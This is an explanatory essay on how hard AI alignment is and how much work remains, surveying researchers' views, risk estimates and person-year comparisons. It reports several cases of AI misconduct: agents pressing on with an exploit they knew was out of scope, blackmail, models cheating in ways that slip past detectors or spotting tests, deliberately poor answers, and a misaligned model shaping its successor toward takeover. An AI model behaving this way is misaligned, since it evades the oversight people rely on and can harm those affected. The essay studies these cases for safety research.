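So far, little evidence suggests that people are leaving the field in large numbers. Papers, funding and enrolment in training programmes have all kept rising. But these figures mostly measure arrivals, so they would change little if a few experienced people left. Losing those people would still harm the field, because it lacks supervisors.

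People also leave a problem because it looks too hard. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute moved from technical research to communications and policy in 2024, although nobody had solved the problems it had worked on. Few people want to work on a problem that seems hopeless or finished, so making a problem easier may attract researchers at first and drive them away later.

A safety method can also make models more capable or more useful, which increases the harm their failures could do. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop it in 2017 to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. It then became a standard part of training commercial language models. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, the number of preprints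 on RLHF and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025.

RLHF improved safety by making models better at doing what users asked. It also made them much better products, which encouraged companies to build larger models and give them more to do. Blaming safety researchers for everything that followed would be unfair, since companies would probably have found another way to make chatbots follow instructions.

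Automated research could also advance both safety and capability, on a larger scale. An AI system that improves a model's score on a deception test can also work on its programming score. Chen and colleagues worry that capability may improve faster than safety because it is easier to test. Checking a programming solution takes minutes, whereas some kinds of misalignment may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Safety researchers could then get far more done than they do today and still fall further behind capability research.

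### Why credit cannot be divided uniquely

Even if researchers could measure effort and productivity perfectly, they could not say how much of the progress each had caused. Suppose both start at 1, then effort doubles and productivity triples. Progress is the product of the two, so it rises from 1 to 6, a gain of 5.

If effort alone had doubled, progress would have risen from 1 to 2, a gain of 1. If productivity alone had tripled, progress would have risen to 3, a gain of 2. The remaining gain of 2 comes from the combination, so it can't be credited to either one alone. Similarly, a farmer who makes a square one-hectare field twice as long and three times as wide gains five hectares. The extra length alone would add one hectare and the extra width alone would add two. The other two are in the corner, which becomes part of the field only if both change.

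The credit for those last two depends on a choice that the data can't settle:

| How to divide the gain of 5 | Due to effort | Due to productivity | Due to both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the joint gain separate | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Count effort first | 1 | 4 | – |
| Count productivity first | 3 | 2 | – |
| Take the average of the two orders | 2 | 3 | – |

Effort gets anywhere from 20% to 60% of the credit, although everyone agrees on the facts. Asking what would have happened without each change doesn't help either. Progress would have been 3 instead of 6 without the extra effort, a loss of 3, and 2 without the higher productivity, a loss of 4. These losses add up to 7, more than the entire gain of 5.

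The links between the two mechanisms make it even harder to divide the credit, because research effort and productivity each have their own causes. Suppose that effort doubled and productivity tripled. Tools built by earlier researchers made work 1.5 times as productive, and training on human text, a change from outside the field, doubled productivity again. If the tools count as a result of research, then research multiplied progress by 3 (twice the effort times 1.5), and the outside change multiplied it by 2. But if effort doubled only because language models had made the problems workable, the outside change accounts for a factor of 4 and the tools for the remaining 1.5.

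How much credit each explanation gets also depends on whether AI labour counts as research effort. If a team of 50 people gets twice as much done with AI assistants, it can be described as twice as productive, or as putting in twice the effort if the assistants count as another 50 people.

The experiment by Chen and colleagues has the same problem. The agents made almost a third less progress on sycophancy without the literature survey. There would have been no agents without Claude, and no scores for them to improve without tests that other researchers had written. If we credit Claude and the tests with all of the progress each, and the survey with almost a third, the shares add up to almost 233%.

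## What researchers estimate: how hard the problem is and how much work remains

Experiments can only measure problems that researchers have already encountered. Experts have to use their judgement to estimate how hard the remaining problems are, and their estimates differ widely.

Several researchers refer to a scale that Chris Olah of Anthropic posted on Twitter, which has five levels of difficulty: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. Apollo was the American programme that put people on the Moon. P versus NP is an open question in computer science about whether every problem whose solution is quick to check is also quick to solve. Olah's diagram includes a curve showing how likely Anthropic considers each level. According to Roger Dearnaley's *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), this curve peaks between steam engine and Apollo and has a second, smaller peak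 near impossible.

Hubinger's own view is close to that curve. In *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem*, he writes that if developers only have to train away misbehaviour that is easy to detect, alignment is either trivial or about as hard as building the steam engine, and he expects them to succeed. But he thinks it could still be as hard as the Apollo program, because the field has seen little evidence against that. He doubts that it is as hard as P versus NP, though he says it could come close.

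### Whether people can learn from their failures

Garriga-Alonso thinks alignment is much easier than people expected because, as Transformer quotes him, "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". AI developers can learn from a model's misbehavior, as engineers learn from a collapsed bridge. This works only if no new model can suddenly become too powerful for anyone to correct the mistake. Garriga-Alonso considers that very unlikely, because new models require enormous amounts of capital, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far been only modest advances on their predecessors.

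He also expects each aligned model to help align the next. For most of its training, the new model is less capable than the old one, so developers can teach it good values while it is still easy to supervise. If this works once, it should work for the model after that.

Hubinger replied that a misaligned model that helps design its successor can align the successor to its own goals rather than to people's, and leave the takeover to a later model. He also expects the gap between one model and the next to widen, because capabilities grow exponentially. Another reader objected that whether growth looks exponential depends on how capabilities are measured. The length of the tasks that models can complete has grown exponentially, but scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, have risen in roughly a straight line. Garriga-Alonso accepted that evidence of models' values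 drifting from one generation to the next would count against his view.

His evidence comes mostly from how current models behave. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* discusses an experiment in which a model acting as a stock trader could make an illegal trade on inside information. The model almost never made the trade when the instructions strongly discouraged it, and almost always did when they strongly encouraged it. He concludes that the model was trying to do what people wanted but had misjudged what that was. Sehwag and colleagues' results are less reassuring, because some of their models chose harmful tools despite an explicit warning. Garriga-Alonso says he isn't fully convinced of his thesis, and that developers should keep watching for signs that it is wrong.

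Dalrymple's change of mind is easier to measure, since he now puts the risk of extinction at 5–8%, between a tenth and a fifth of his old estimate. Transformer reports that he finds current models better aligned than he expected and is optimistic about using weaker, aligned models to monitor stronger ones. His new estimate assumes no further progress on alignment, so by that estimate even a perfect solution would lower the risk of extinction by only 5–8 percentage points. That would still be a great benefit, since a 5% chance of extinction could make AI the biggest threat humanity faces.

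### How much of the problem people have to solve themselves

In January 2026 Leike was more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been, partly because he doesn't think people need to work out how to align superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). In *Alignment is not solved*, he argues that they only need to build a model that is as good at alignment research as they are, and that they can trust to do it. The model would work at roughly human level in a field its supervisors know well, so they could still read and check its work. If people could find a way to align superintelligence, so could this model.

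Leike still insists that somebody has to do the work. AI systems are starting to automate AI research, so capabilities may soon improve much faster and leave little time. Developers can now easily improve a model's behaviour, but he says it would also be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude that is just as capable.

Hubinger supports the same plan, but doubts that it will let people avoid the hard problems. AI will probably take over alignment research gradually, so people may still be doing much of it when those problems arrive. The automated researcher must itself be aligned, which may require solving some of them first. People who have never worked on these problems will also find it difficult to direct the AI or judge its work. And if companies are racing one another, there may be too little time to leave everything until the end.

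In early 2024, Hubinger estimated the probability of three ways that training could go catastrophically wrong. His lowest estimate was for the danger that learning to predict text is enough to make a model misaligned, and he has since reduced it further. He gave 10–15% to the danger that later training accidentally favours a misaligned character, and 20–25% to the danger that training on long real-world tasks creates agents with their own goals. The essay gives no new figures for these two. Recent good results have therefore changed his mind mainly about the danger he already considered least likely.

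Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose work started the field in the early 2000s, is more pessimistic. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, he argued that people have to align a dangerously capable AI correctly on the first critical try, because failure would leave nobody alive to learn from the mistake. A related argument, known as the sharp left turn, is that methods that work on weaker models stop working once a model is much smarter than its designers. According to Dearnaley, Yudkowsky has dropped several of his 2022 concerns because language models turned out differently, but he still expects disaster unless development slows down.

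Garriga-Alonso and Yudkowsky disagree about whether people will survive the first serious AI failure, and they could still disagree about this even if they agreed completely about how well today's models behave.

### How much depends on trying

Greenblatt thinks the risk of an AI takeover depends heavily on what people do. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), he estimates a 7% risk under Plan A, which requires the political will for international coordination and a large investment in safety. Under Plan D, a small team inside a company works on safety with limited computing power and little institutional support. Under Plan E, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort, and he estimates a 75% risk. On a Redwood Research podcast, he put the overall risk of a takeover by misaligned AI at about 35%.

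The difference between 7% and 75% isn't an estimate of what more research would achieve, because the plans also differ in how much time people have, how much computing power goes to safety and whether companies act on what researchers find. Coordination between governments could greatly reduce the risk even if researchers became no more productive. The percentages are also one person's guesses about different futures, at most one of which will happen.

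AI researcher Stuart Russell believes that safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. The magazine Transformer quotes him as saying in December 2025 that companies need to make their systems "millions of times safer" to reach the level of risk people accept from nuclear reactors.

In *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, Dickens (2026) expects any success to come from luck because so little effort is going into the problem. He can't see how the probability of extinction could be below 25% on the current course. Greenblatt and Dickens both think people could do far more than they are doing. If alignment works out at the present level of effort, Dickens would conclude that the problem was easy enough for an inadequate effort to solve.

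### Views after the incidents of summer 2026

Garriga-Alonso, Dalrymple and Leike gave the views above before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack fits part of Garriga-Alonso's argument, because people survived the failure and could study it. But it fits poorly with his description of current models as "really nice and somewhat naive", since one agent noted that the exploit was out of scope but carried on.

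In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hubinger publicly backed him, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%, and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

This sounds much gloomier than his essay, which calls current models "pretty well aligned", but he may not have changed his mind. The essay already described supervising superhuman AI as an unsolved problem, and his 2024 figures imply at least a 20% chance that training goes catastrophically wrong. Those figures had no ten-year limit and included catastrophes that some people survive, so they can't show whether he has become more or less worried.

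Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the company's board in the same week. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it "without more robust alignment". His warning doesn't include an estimate of how hard that alignment would be to achieve.

Greenblatt expects very capable models to be harder to align, as he explains in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*. At present, developers test a model, notice that it does something bad, find the training data responsible and change that data. Anthropic stopped the blackmail in much this way. Greenblatt expects this process to break down once models can detect tests and do work that people can't follow.

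He also describes how fixing one kind of cheating could encourage a worse kind. A company notices that its model cheats, builds a better detector and trains the model against it. The model may then learn to cheat in ways that the detector misses. If the company discovers some of this cheating months later and trains against it too, the training rewards cheating that stays hidden for longer.

Dwarkesh Patel, who was interviewing him, objected that the model could instead learn not to cheat, just as children punished for stealing biscuits don't usually become adults who merely hide their stealing. He added that Claude's audit results had improved while Anthropic greatly increased the amount of training by trial and error. There is evidence for both views in Anthropic's own models, since Sonnet 4.5 had mostly learned to pass a particular test, while Opus 4.5 had learned to behave well more generally.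 What a model learns seems to depend on how developers train it, and they could tell these two models apart only because they could still recognise the bad behaviour.

### Counting the work in person-years

Dearnaley, who has followed the field since 2009, tried to express Olah's levels as amounts of work. He asked AI models to estimate how many person-years each comparison project had taken, then compared the state of AI safety with the state of those projects after a similar amount of work.

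| Project | Person-years | What the estimate includes |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety, 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 | Safety work only, including thermodynamics and boiler inspections |
| Apollo and its precursors, 1903–1972 | 3.3–3.7 million | All the rocketry that led to the Moon landings |
| P versus NP, 1971–2026 | 3,000–6,000 | Work so far on an unsolved problem |
| AI safety, 2001–2026 | 3,600–27,000 | Work so far, including part-time work |

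The last range is so wide because the AI models disagreed. One of ChatGPT's estimates was 12,000–26,000 person-years, while one of Claude's was 5,300–8,700. Dearnaley couldn't find a clear reason for the difference and wondered whether one model was deliberately giving a bad answer. He combined the lowest and highest figures, added some research on how neural networks learn, and took about 10,000 as the middle.

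Dearnaley estimates that work on steam-engine safety reached 3,600 person-years around 1870. Engineers had safety valves and had begun regular boiler inspections, but 75–88% of the work still lay ahead. The total reached 10,000 person-years in the 1880s, when the work was nearly finished. Few people in AI safety would say their own field is nearly finished, so Dearnaley considers AI safety the harder problem.

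Rocketry reached 10,000 person-years of work around 1950 and 27,000 around 1954. At that time, most informed observers would have said that a Moon landing was decades or generations away. Dearnaley's impression is that AI safety is further along than rocketry was then, so he thinks it will probably take less work than Apollo.

P versus NP shows that Olah's scale reflects more than the amount of work. Dearnaley guesses that solving P versus NP will take 6,000–60,000 person-years in total, roughly as much as steam-engine safety and far less than Apollo. But only a few people can do this work, and an extra billion dollars wouldn't produce many more of them. Apollo was harder in terms of total research effort, but money could speed it up.

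Dearnaley says it is easier to believe that alignment resembles P versus NP if you also believe that most current safety research will be useless for superintelligence and that success depends on an abstract discovery hardly anyone is working on. He is sceptical of both. He argues that people in most fields achieve safety by adding precautions and fixing weaknesses one at a time, although cryptography is an exception.

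He also disputes that controlling something smarter than us requires methods too clever for it to understand. Evolution got people to care for their children with fairly simple brain chemistry, and people who understand how it works usually go on caring. But he acknowledges that evolution selected for having as many descendants as possible, and he has never become a sperm donor. Simple mechanisms can motivate an intelligent being, but perhaps not to do what their designer intended, which is the worry about AI.

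Dearnaley's final estimate is that the field has done about 10% of the work, or perhaps 20% excluding the routine part. He calls this a gut feeling but is fairly certain the figure isn't 40%. If the 10,000 person-years spent so far are 10–20% of the work, the total is 50,000–100,000 person-years, more than steam-engine safety took and far less than Apollo.

His own estimate of the risk has fallen by at least half over the years, and he credits both easier problems and more research. Language models made some old concerns obsolete, one concern no longer convinced him after he looked into it, and he attributes some of the good news to luck. He says other improvements took real work, but he doesn't say how much each factor contributed.

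### Checking the estimates

The person-year figures are much less reliable than they look in a table. In the estimate for steam-engine safety, boiler inspectors account for 10,000–20,000 person-years, about two-thirds of the total. But the AI model's notes describe 500–1,500 inspectors working for 45 years, or 22,500–67,500 person-years. If the notes are right, the total is 25,000–77,000. Research, engineering and safety codes alone took 2,600–9,500 person-years, and AI safety may already have had more work than that.

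The comparison with Apollo has a different weakness, because the Apollo figure includes building the rockets and flying them to the Moon, while the steam-engine figure covers only safety. It would be fair to compare Apollo with all the work on making AI both capable and safe. About 97% of the Apollo work took place in the final 14 years, so someone looking at rocketry in 1954 could hardly have guessed how much work remained.

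McAleese's head count can be used to check the figure for AI safety. A field that has grown by 21% a year to reach 604 technical staff has accumulated about 3,200 person-years of work. Including everyone in policy and advocacy would bring this to 5,800 at most. Claude's estimate of 5,000–7,500 person-years for the people who meet McAleese's criteria therefore looks somewhat high. A total of 10,000 person-years is plausible only if much of the work was done outside the organisations on his list. The number of outside authors at conferences suggests this is possible.

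Dearnaley says the wide range for AI safety, 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, matters less than one might expect because the other fields were growing so fast. That is true of rocketry, which went from the low figure to the high one in only nine years. But for steam engines, at least three-quarters of the work remained at 3,600 person-years, and the work was finished or nearly finished at 27,000.

### How far the field could get in five years

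Dearnaley also projects how much of the work the field could finish in the next five years, using McAleese's growth rate of roughly 20% a year. At that rate, the workforce would be about 2.5 times as large in five years (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5). The total work done would grow by the same factor, assuming the field has always grown at this rate. If the field is 10% done today, it would be 25% done in five years, and if it is 20% done, it would be 50% done.

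If the AI safety workforce began growing by 50% a year now, it would be 7.6 times as large in five years, but the total work done would be only about four times as large. After growing by 20% a year, the field has done as much work as its present staff could do in 5.5 years. Five years of faster growth would add another 16 years of work at the present staff level, for a total of 21.5. The field would then be 40% or 80% done, depending on whether it is 10% or 20% done today.

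These percentages assume that progress is proportional to total work. Logarithmic returns would give different figures. Suppose the field consists of many problems, and researchers solve the easiest after 1,000 person-years of total work and the hardest after 100,000, with the rest spread evenly on a logarithmic scale in between. After 10,000 person-years, they would have done 10% of the work but solved half of the problems.

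| | Today | In five years at 20% growth | In five years at 50% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total work (person-years) | 10,000 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Share of the work done | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| Share of the problems solved | 50% | 70% | 80% |

If progress is proportional to work, growing the field by 50% a year instead of 20% doubles its progress over the next five years, from 15 percentage points to 30. If returns are logarithmic, the gain rises only from 20 points to 30. For a given growth rate, the end date is the same under both assumptions, because the last problem still takes 100,000 person-years. The field would finish in about 12.6 years at 20% growth and 7.5 years at 50%. Dearnaley would like the work finished in about five.

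Solving half the problems is less reassuring if supervising superhuman AI is among the last to be solved. Dearnaley also expects a long final stage in which people know roughly what to do but have to keep reducing the chance of failure. Large numbers of people worked on steam-engine safety and Apollo near the end of those efforts.

AI labour could make the projection far too pessimistic. Dearnaley thinks capable AI systems might contribute millions of person-years within a few years, though people would still have to plan the research and check it. He wouldn't let an imperfectly aligned AI do the rest of the work unsupervised. The projection could also be too optimistic, because some of the work already done may no longer help if developers replace language models with a different kind of AI.

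### What surveys add

Surveys include many more people, but questions about risk don't measure how hard people think alignment is. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that about 3% of AI researchers raised existential threat, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. A larger group worried about the control or alignment of future AI. Someone can believe that superintelligence would be almost impossible to align and still not worry, because they don't expect anyone to build it.

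Estimates of risk also depend on how fast people expect capabilities to grow. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if capabilities progress rapidly by 2030. That expert attributes about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow.

People who see a high risk may also see little benefit in more research. Before a meeting in February 2026, 59 leading figures in AI safety and related fields estimated the chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses power before 2100. Their median estimate was 25%, with a range from 5% to 95%. Yet on average the group leaned slightly towards spending less on the danger of a takeover by misaligned AI. When asked to choose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, only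 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14, below policy and advocacy. One reader pointed out that people may have interpreted the spending question differently, with some assuming a fixed budget and others a growing one.

The same reader objected that the organisers had invited people who already shared much of their outlook, and had given them essays by prominent members of the group. An organiser replied that many of the invitees had thought about these questions long before. Either way, these 59 answers are weaker evidence than 59 independent answers would be.

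### Shared evidence and different questions

The named researchers aren't independent of one another either. Leike, Hubinger and Olah all work at Anthropic. Hubinger first wrote his essay for colleagues there, and he thanks Leike and Olah for their comments. Dearnaley recommends the essay to his readers. Garriga-Alonso used to work at Redwood Research, where Greenblatt is chief scientist. These researchers mostly rely on the same experiments, many of them on Claude, so if those experiments are misleading, they could all be wrong.

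These researchers differ more in their incentives than in their evidence. Garriga-Alonso warns that people who work on a problem have a reason to make it seem bigger, because this makes them important and their jobs secure. Dearnaley suspects that some people who call alignment trivial have a financial motive. He adds that a safety-minded company like Anthropic probably attracts people with moderate views of the risk, since those who see little risk may prefer a different company and those who see great risk may refuse to work for any AI company. Some people dismissed Hubinger's September warning as marketing because Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public.

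They are also estimating different things, which can make them seem further apart than they are. Greenblatt's 35% is the chance of an AI takeover, and he has guessed elsewhere that a takeover would lead to human extinction about a quarter of the time. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 9% chance of extinction, close to Dalrymple's 5–8% and not far from Hubinger's "more than 10%". But Dalrymple assumes no further progress on alignment, and Hubinger's estimate covers only the next ten years.

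A change in one person's estimate is easier to interpret than a difference between two people, because one person's temperament and definitions probably stay much the same. Dearnaley, Dalrymple and Leike all became more optimistic in the years up to early 2026. Dearnaley notes that someone who keeps revising an estimate in the same direction may have started out too pessimistic or given earlier evidence too little weight. All three changed their minds mainly because of what they learned from language models that people can still supervise. Yudkowsky and Hubinger could accept all of that evidence and still expect the next stage to be much harder.
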